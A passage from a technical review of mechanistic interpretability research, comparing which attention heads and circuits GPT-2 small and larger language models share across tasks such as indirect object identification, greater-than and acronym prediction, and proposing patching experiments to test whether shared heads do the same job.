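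A failure in one direction is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because EAP-IG doesn't reliably find the best circuit for a variant, and differences in search quality could easily produce such failures. The circuit found on prompts that begin with the repeated name ("When John and Mary…") did better on four of the other six variants than the circuits found on those variants. For example, it scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the passive circuit scored 0.52.

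### Using this variation as a yardstick

These results give a rough standard for comparing tasks. EAP-IG finds an edge overlap of about 0.5 or more between two versions of one task, or even between two samples of the same prompts. An overlap of 0.3 could still come from two versions of one task if their wording differs as much as it does between names and letters.

Rai and colleagues also compare two tasks in GPT-2 small. In sequence completion, a standard test of induction, the model sees a repeated list of names and must supply the next one. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, on sequence completion, and on an equal mixture of the two. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 27% were in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, these figures imply that the overlap between IOI and sequence completion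 is between 0.16 and 0.44.

That range includes the 0.30 for names and letters, so edge overlap may not distinguish a different task from a different version of IOI. Testing each circuit on another task or version distinguishes the two cases much better. The IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion, compared with 0.60 for that task's own circuit. The sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than having no circuit. The letter version's circuit, however, scored 0.60 on ordinary IOI prompts.

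The mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, at least as well as either task's own circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Even a circuit for one task could combine several mechanisms, since most IOI datasets mix prompts that begin with the repeated name and prompts that begin with the other name.

### Twelve tasks in GPT-2 small

*Beyond Patching* compares 12 tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, greater-than, coloured objects and gendered pronouns. Its method ranks components without altered prompts. For each task, the researchers wrote 100 prompts and five paraphrases of each. They calculated how changes to each component's weights would affect the model's error, and looked for patterns in these gradients that were stable across the prompts. For attention heads, they used only the OV weights, so the method compares heads' outputs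 more directly than their attention patterns.

On IOI, the ten heads ranked highest by the new method were all on Wang and colleagues' list of 26, as were the ten ranked highest by EAP-IG. This supports the hand-traced list, at least for its most important heads. Further down the ranking, the new method did worse than EAP-IG at finding the induction and duplicate-token heads.

To compare tasks, the researchers measured how closely the gradient patterns for a component matched across each pair of tasks, and gave more weight to components that were important in both. They then sorted components into groups:

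- **Universal** components match across most pairs of tasks.
- **Family** components match mainly within a group of related tasks, such as predicting later years and higher prices.
- **Task-specific** components matter much more for one task than for any other.

The remaining components have no clear pattern. Components count as universal if their scores are in the top tenth, so the method will tend to label some components universal no matter how little the tasks have in common.

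The researchers therefore also tested each group by restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with it. The table shows the average change in logit difference. For other tasks, it includes only effects that stood out from those of random groups of the same size.

| Group | Attention heads | Effect on its own tasks | Largest effects on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.1, 0.9, 1.6, 1.7, 1.10, 1.11, 2.1, 2.7, 2.9 | from +0.86 on IOI to +4.51 on gender bias | none, since all 12 tasks are its own |
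| Greater-than | mainly 9.1 and 10.7 | +0.32 for years, +0.40 for prices | −0.50 on IOI, −0.30 on coloured objects |
| IOI | 7.3, 7.9, 8.3, 8.6, 9.6, 9.9, 10.2 (six of these in the test) | +0.67 | −0.53 on coloured objects |

The universal heads are all in layers 0 to 2, and the specialised heads are in layers 7 to 11. Of the nine universal heads, only head 0.1 is in any of the four hand-traced GPT-2 small circuits, and it is in two of them, IOI and greater-than. Its universal label supports the idea that it does general processing that many tasks need.

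The hand-traced lists unsurprisingly omit the other eight heads, since patching can miss a head that performs the same necessary function on both prompts. Such lists may therefore leave out the most widely shared heads in the model.

However, *Beyond Patching* labels no attention heads in layers 3 to 6 as universal, family or task-specific, even though four of the ten heads shared between hand-traced circuits are in those layers (4.11, 5.5, 5.8 and 6.9). This may be partly because its method is less sensitive to induction heads. The paper also has no label for a head that serves two tasks from different families, such as IOI and greater-than.

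The greater-than group includes 9.1, the head with the clearest direct effect in Hanna and colleagues' circuit. The group's other main head, 10.7, is not in that circuit. It is a negative name mover in IOI, which could explain why the greater-than group lowers the IOI score. If 10.7 belongs in the greater-than circuit, that circuit shares one more head with the IOI circuit than the hand-traced lists show.

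The IOI group includes S-inhibition heads, name movers and a backup name mover. Whether a head is labeled "task-specific" depends on which tasks are tested. Head 9.9 is in the IOI group, but it is also a letter mover in the acronym circuit, and acronyms were not among the 12 tasks.

Head 8.11, which the acronym and greater-than circuits share, may be more widely used than any head in the hand-traced comparison. In *Beyond Patching*, it has its strongest effect relative to chance when the model names the country for a given capital. It also has clear effects on naming a person's country, gender bias and the greater-than task. It would probably appear in three or more circuits if researchers traced more tasks.

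The study found no heads dedicated to pronouns. Two heads that specialise in making verbs agree with their subjects also raised the scores for gendered pronouns and gender bias. This suggests that the model predicts pronouns partly with heads that track the subject of a sentence for other purposes. Scores for different tasks are on different scales, so the result doesn't show that these heads matter more for pronouns than for verbs.

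These results call for some caution because the paper's text and table disagree in several places about how many components are in a group or which tasks it affects. For example, according to the text, the IOI and greater-than groups have no notable effect on other tasks, but the table marks the negative effects above as statistically significant.

The layer pattern also did not hold in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size with the same number of layers and heads. The task families were nearly the same, but the universal heads were in layers 9 and 10, and layers 0 to 4 had no labelled heads. Early universal heads may therefore be a feature of GPT-2 small rather than of small language models in general.

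*Beyond Patching* also found that IOI and coloured objects did not form a family, although Merullo and colleagues found that the two tasks share 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small does the colour task poorly, so this is only weak evidence against Merullo and colleagues' result.

### Shared components in larger models

The remaining studies examine models other than GPT-2. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The researchers ran EAP-IG on 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks for each prompt. They defined each task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

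These circuits were consistent within a task. For the median combination of model and task, 89% of the components in a single prompt's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Circuits for two different tasks had an intersection over union of 0.56 on average, and removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

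MLP blocks account for much of this overlap. They make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits with 22 each would share at least 18, an overlap of 0.69 or more, even if the tasks had nothing in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, the components shared across tasks are also mostly MLP blocks, and the few shared attention heads have general-purpose roles.

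The GPT-2 comparisons include only attention heads, so they avoid this source of overlap. If GPT-2 is similar, adding the MLPs would raise the overlap between IOI and most other tasks without showing a special connection between them.

The researchers found the opposite pattern among individual MLP neurons. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's, but the neurons varied greatly between prompts. A median of only 3.9% of a prompt's neurons were in the task's circuit. Whether tasks appear to share components therefore depends on the size of the components compared.

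The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. The researchers repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal that runs backwards through the model. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under EAP-IG. This is a reason to distrust comparisons between circuits from different teams, such as those for IOI and acronyms, because the different methods could have made similar circuits look less alike than they are.

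### Running one task with another task's circuit

Kisako and colleagues measured both shared edges and whether one task's circuit can perform another. They studied ten language and arithmetic tasks in five Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models. To test task B's circuit on task A, they ran the model on a normal prompt from task A but replaced the values on every edge outside B's circuit with values from the altered version of that prompt. Only the list of edges comes from task B. The score is the average over pairs of prompts of

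$$\frac{m^{(A \leftarrow B)}(x) - m(\tilde{x})}{m(x)-m(\tilde{x})}$$

where $m^{(A \leftarrow B)}(x)$ is the score with B's circuit. As before, 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than the altered prompt.

The circuits depended more on the type of task than on the words in the prompt. Arithmetic circuits were similar whether the numbers appeared as digits or as words, but the model used different circuits for the same expression depending on whether it had to calculate the answer or spell out the expression. Language and arithmetic circuits were largely separate, even when both tasks involved working out the structure of the input.

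The studies measured different things, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that circuits are not specific to tasks. Two circuits can contain the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. Removing a whole block disrupts every task that uses it, whereas Kisako and colleagues replaced only some of a block's connections.

Rai and colleagues report similar tests for IOI in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their other tasks, entity binding, resembles the coloured objects task. For example, given a prompt in which medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, the model has to name the object in box D.

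| Other task | IOI circuit on that task | That task's own circuit | Other task's circuit on IOI | IOI's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Sequence completion | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| Arithmetic | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 1.06 |

The IOI circuit can partly perform the two tasks that involve finding an item in the text, and the circuits for those tasks can partly perform IOI. There is almost no transfer between IOI and arithmetic. This fits the pattern in GPT-2 medium, where IOI overlaps much more with coloured objects than with greater-than. However, the transfer result comes from a much larger model and doesn't show which heads are responsible.

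Edge overlap can also understate how similarly two circuits perform. In the same Llama model, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" had an overlap of only 0.35, yet their scores differed by no more than 0.03 on either type of prompt.

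## Does a shared head do the same job in each task?

A shared head does the same job in two tasks, in the useful sense, if one short description, such as "copies the word it attends to", covers what it does in both. In a narrower sense, every head always does the same thing because its weights don't change between tasks. Its QK half compares queries with keys in the same way, and its OV half applies the same transformation to its input. There are three ways to interpret a shared head, and they lead to different predictions.

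| Reading | What the head does on other text | Its connections to other components |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose head | the same operation wherever the right cue appears | can differ between tasks |
| Part of a shared sub-circuit | the same operation | the same in both tasks |
| Coincidental reuse | one operation in some contexts and an unrelated one in others | no reason to match |

### Early heads on random text

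Two tasks can share a cue such as a repeated word, so finding the same behaviour in both is only moderate evidence that a head is general-purpose. Meaningless text is a harder test. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, followed by the same 100 tokens, and measured each head's average attention to the previous token, to the earlier copy of the current token, and to the token after that copy.

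| Heads | Result on random repeated text |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | the two highest previous-token scores in the model |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | among the three highest duplicate-token scores |
| Fuzzy duplicate-token head 0.10 | no clear duplicate-token pattern |
| Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | among the five highest induction scores |
| Name movers and backup name movers | most raise the score of the correct next token |
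| Negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 | lower the score of the correct next token |

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 best fit the view that shared heads are general-purpose. They attend to the previous token in the IOI and acronym tasks, and also in meaningless text.

The test may have underestimated how well head 0.10 matches duplicates, because the two copies of each token were 100 tokens apart. In ordinary web text, this head matches duplicates only over short distances. It mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, the head attends to the earlier occurrence.

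This behaviour may explain why head 0.1, which matches the repeated name in IOI, also acts at "32" in greater-than, where there is no earlier "32" to match. A head that attends to tokens identical to the current one always has at least one match, the current token itself. Head 0.1 could therefore follow one rule in both tasks and process "32" in place, though this is only a guess.

The induction heads are also general-purpose, but they aren't interchangeable. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compares head 5.5 with 5.1, another induction head in the same layer. On random text where only one token repeated, 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction would predict, while 5.1 put less than 0.3 there. When two or more tokens in a row repeated, 5.1's share rose above 0.7.

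They found the same difference in real text. They took passages with a longer repeat and altered an earlier token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

This would explain why head 5.5 is on both the IOI and greater-than lists, while 5.1 is only on the greater-than list. In IOI, "John" repeats but the word before it usually doesn't, so only 5.5 has a strong cue. In greater-than, the whole phrase "the year 17" repeats, so 5.1 has one too. Shortening the prompt to "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" would test this. If the explanation is right, 5.1 should matter much less.

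### Copying a name and recalling a capital

Most of the name movers and backups raise the score of the next token on random repeated text, so their function isn't limited to names. But a higher score alone doesn't show that a head raises it by attending to the earlier copy of the token, as it would in IOI. The same test includes attention measurements for every head, which can help check this.

Four of the seven heads used in the capitals task in GPT-2 medium (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are also movers in IOI and coloured objects, where they raise the score of the word they attend to. In the capitals task, they attend to "France" but raise the score of "Paris", which is copying only in a looser sense.

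The operation could still be the same if "Paris" is already available at the position of "France". Merullo and colleagues expected this because Geva and colleagues had found that early MLPs add facts about a subject at its own position and later attention heads extract them. The patching results are consistent with this. The heads' values at the country's position affected what the heads write more than their queries or keys did, and these values depend mostly on MLPs in the early layers.

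But the result would look much the same if the heads did some of the conversion themselves. Their OV circuits could turn a representation of France into "Paris", and patching the early MLPs would still disrupt that step. The score also compares one capital with another, so it would not show whether a head raised the logit for "France" as much as the logit for "Paris".

A version of the copy score could distinguish between these explanations. The test would give each head the representation of "France" from just after the first MLP, before later MLPs have added to it. A head that copies should promote "France", while one that converts countries to capitals should promote "Paris". Until someone runs this test, these four heads can fairly be called "movers" in the loose sense that they carry information from one position to the output, but it is less certain that they copy the way they do with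 names.

The backup heads raise a different problem, because their behaviour depends on other heads. *Copy Suppression* used the model's weights to calculate how the name movers' output changes the attention of later heads, and found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers write it. This agrees with the dose experiments by Ahmad and colleagues.

Head 10.10 could do the same job in IOI and in acronym prediction, even though it is only a backup name mover in IOI. Only one of the three main name movers, 9.9, is also in the acronym circuit, which may let 10.10 contribute more there.

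### Copy suppression in head 10.7

In IOI, head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary", even though "Mary" is the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* explains this as an instance of what the head does throughout ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", a word that has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

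To test this account, the researchers sampled cases from web text where removing the head changed the model's predictions most, and 80% of those cases met their criteria for copy suppression. They also examined the weights. For about 96% of the vocabulary, when the query represented a prediction of a token, that same token attracted the most attention. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores fell most.

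They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The head could read only from words that the model was already predicting strongly, and could write only the part of its output that lowers the score of the word it reads. The share of the head's effect that this stripped-down version preserves is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

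Here $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions without the head's direct effect. $\overline{D}_{\text{suppression only}}$ is the same average for the stripped-down head. The result was 76.9%. The remaining 23.1% could come from other functions of the head or from an imperfect description of suppression. The paper doesn't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a word.

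In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses it because "Mary" is in the prompt. The head cannot distinguish this correct copy from an incorrect one. It is general-purpose, and the label "negative name mover" describes only its effect on names. On random repeated text, 10.7 also had the strongest negative effect of any head on the token that induction would predict.

This account changed the earlier understanding of negative heads. Wang and colleagues had speculated that these heads hedge, making the model less confident when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* found some support for that idea, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But *Copy Suppression* also points out that this change could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

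Copy suppression also explains part of the model's recovery after researchers remove the name movers. If nothing predicts "Mary" early on, the negative heads have nothing to suppress. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the recovery that later heads provide.

The same operation may help with greater-than. Earlier heads copy the start year, 32, to the end of the prompt, and suppressing it would be useful because 32 is a wrong answer that has already appeared in the text. This fits the result in *Beyond Patching*, where a group made up mainly of heads 9.1 and 10.7 raised the score on greater-than and lowered it on IOI. Head 10.7 could be doing the same job in both tasks and still have opposite effects, because the copied word is the right answer in IOI but a wrong one in greater-than.

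### Heads with several functions

Few heads seem to be as simple to describe as 10.7. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different tasks.

They reached this figure with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a question or a repeated word. For each layer, the team trained one autoencoder on the combined head outputs, then used the weights to calculate how much each head contributes to each feature.

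Reading examples of the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads showed that all ten were closely related for only 14 heads. The other 130 had features that seemed to have little to do with one another.

The autoencoder features of one of these heads, 10.2, suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps predict the random-looking characters in web addresses that begin "pic.twitter.com/". The team tested this without the autoencoder by writing prompts for each task and removing the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

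Head 10.2 is also a backup name mover in IOI, where it attends to both names and writes both. Copying digits fits well with that role, but predicting characters in a web address doesn't, because the next character usually isn't in the text to copy. The head therefore seems to have a copying function that several tasks could share and a second function with no obvious connection to copying. If 10.2 appeared in another circuit, researchers would need to check which function it performed there.

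Among the shared heads, 9.7 and 5.8 are the main candidates for coincidental reuse, although a loose form of induction could explain both roles of 5.8. The S-inhibition head 8.10 may also have a second function, since *Copy Suppression* found that in ordinary text it makes the model's predictions noticeably less certain, as the negative heads do.

The 90% figure depends on how broadly a reader defines a task. Copying names and copying digits could count as one task or two. Ten features is also a small sample, and a plausible label can be misleading.

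*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives an example of the last problem. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the IOI prompts in which the object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% for other objects. The feature most strongly linked to failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of the word. But accuracy on those prompts didn't improve when the researchers removed the feature; it went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated the prompts with five different random seeds, this feature ranked first only once.

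That study used features of the whole residual stream, so it doesn't test the labels that Kissane and colleagues gave to heads. But it shows why the ablations of head 10.2 are better evidence than the head's features. Most of the other 129 heads haven't been checked this way, so the 90% is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Whether the connections recur

The hand-traced circuits provide little evidence that connections recur between tasks. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 feed the S-inhibition heads in IOI, but they feed MLP 8 in greater-than. In GPT-2 medium, the early heads connect to the mover heads through inhibition heads in IOI and through content gatherer heads in coloured objects. We would expect this if the heads were general-purpose and the model combined them differently for each task.

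The best candidate for a shared sub-circuit is the link from the inhibition heads to the movers. Forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours showed that this link can work in coloured objects, but the unmodified model doesn't use it that way. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues studied the link in GPT-2 small. They started with the composition score, which measures how well the output of one head lines up with the input of a later one:

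$$\frac{\|W_1 W_2\|_F}{\|W_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F}$$

Here $W_1$ describes what the earlier head writes, $W_2$ describes what the later head reads, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful, because pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The team then split each head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. This made the connections much clearer. One component of inhibition head 8.6 lined up with the queries and keys of name mover 9.9 far better than the rest, five standard deviations above the average. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 lined up similarly with the inhibition heads.

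Editing the model confirmed that these narrow channels matter. For most of the inhibition heads, removing the single best component reduced head 9.9's attention bias toward "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. Swapping the contents of the inhibition channels between two IOI prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer only 35% of the time, so other signals also contribute.

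The same channels control which object the model picks in the laundry list task. This is good evidence that two tasks can share a connection between heads, not just the heads themselves. But the model doesn't use the channels in exactly the same way in both tasks. One direction is enough to choose between two names, while reaching every item in a longer list took three directions, from heads 7.9 and 8.6.

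The team looked for a similar one- or two-dimensional channel between previous-token heads and induction heads but did not find one, which makes it harder to check whether that connection recurs.

Kissane and colleagues also found that the signal reaching the inhibition heads contains features that respond to whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". Wang and colleagues had expected the signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". To test their finding, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts.

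| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the name | 93% |
| "and" replaced with "alongside" | 43% |

The percentages are relative to setting those outputs to zero. Changing the word "and" did far more damage than changing all the names and distances, so the signal depends heavily on that word.

Greater-than and acronym prompts don't contain "and", so heads 5.5 and 5.8 can't send this signal in those tasks, though they could still follow the same attention rule. A head can perform the same operation in two tasks but pass on different information, so the connections need to be tested separately.

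Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, mapped the connections without choosing a task, by calculating the composition score for every pair of components in seven models, including GPT-2 small and medium. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the IOI study.) If the components had random orientations, the square of the score would average $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, 768 in GPT-2 small. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were coupled either far more or far less strongly than chance would give.

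Many pairs of heads line up much better than random matrices would, so a strong score doesn't mean that two heads belong to the same circuit. This may be why whole-head scores looked like noise in *Talking Heads*.

The map is more informative about groups of heads. One community of strongly coupled heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads and two of its three main name movers. Removing this community reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text by 94.7%. This agrees with the finding that the name movers help on random repeated text, and it makes a general copying sub-circuit more plausible. However, removing the induction heads alone might have caused most of this reduction.

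The map also shows which connections the weights allow. Researchers could use it to choose pairs of heads to test on both IOI and acronym prompts, but they would have to run the model on those prompts to see which connections each task uses.

### Patching a head's output from one task into another

The most direct test would be to insert a shared head's output from one task into the other. Wang and colleagues did a similar test with the S-inhibition heads between different versions of IOI, and the logit difference changed roughly as their account predicted. None of the studies above includes such a test between two of the hand-traced tasks.

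The previous-token heads would be a good place to start, because later heads must decode their output. In "When Mary and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name "John" appears only once, so the induction heads should not attend from "John" to "went". A researcher could run the acronym prompt "The Cane John Lender (" and save the outputs of heads 2.2 and 4.11 at the capital " L", which comes straight after "John". Inserting those outputs at "went" should make later heads process the IOI sentence as if "went" had followed "John".

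If the two heads record the previous token in the same form in both tasks, heads 5.5 and 6.9 should start to attend from "John" to "went". If the reuse is coincidental, the inserted outputs should work no better than outputs from the same acronym prompt with "Paul" instead of "John". This control matters because inserting anything from a different kind of text may disturb the model.

A test of the induction heads would need to cover both their operation and their connections. If heads 5.5 and 6.9 simply promote the token they attend to, inserting their IOI output at the end of a greater-than prompt should raise the score of "went". Inserting their greater-than output at the second "John" should not help the S-inhibition heads find the first "John", since that output contains no information about "and". If both predictions held, the heads would be general-purpose, but their connection to the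 S-inhibition heads would be specific to IOI.

A patch that tests for a shared sub-circuit should reach only one receiving head. A researcher could save the outputs of the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts where the first name is the wrong answer, then insert them into the laundry list task only along the path to the queries of head 9.9. If the two tasks share the connection, head 9.9 should avoid attending to the first object, whatever it is. *Talking Heads* ran a similar test, but it used directions calculated from the weights instead of outputs the heads had produced on another task.

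The same patch would provide little information about heads 9.9 and 10.10. They write almost directly to the logits, so an output that promotes "L" in an acronym prompt will probably promote "L" in any other prompt. Patching the signals that determine where these heads attend would be more useful.

A failed patch would be harder to interpret than a successful one. The head might do unrelated jobs in the two tasks, or the surrounding components might differ too much between the prompts for its output to have the usual effect. Patching between two differently worded prompts for the same task would show how much of the effect disappears because of differences in the surrounding components alone.
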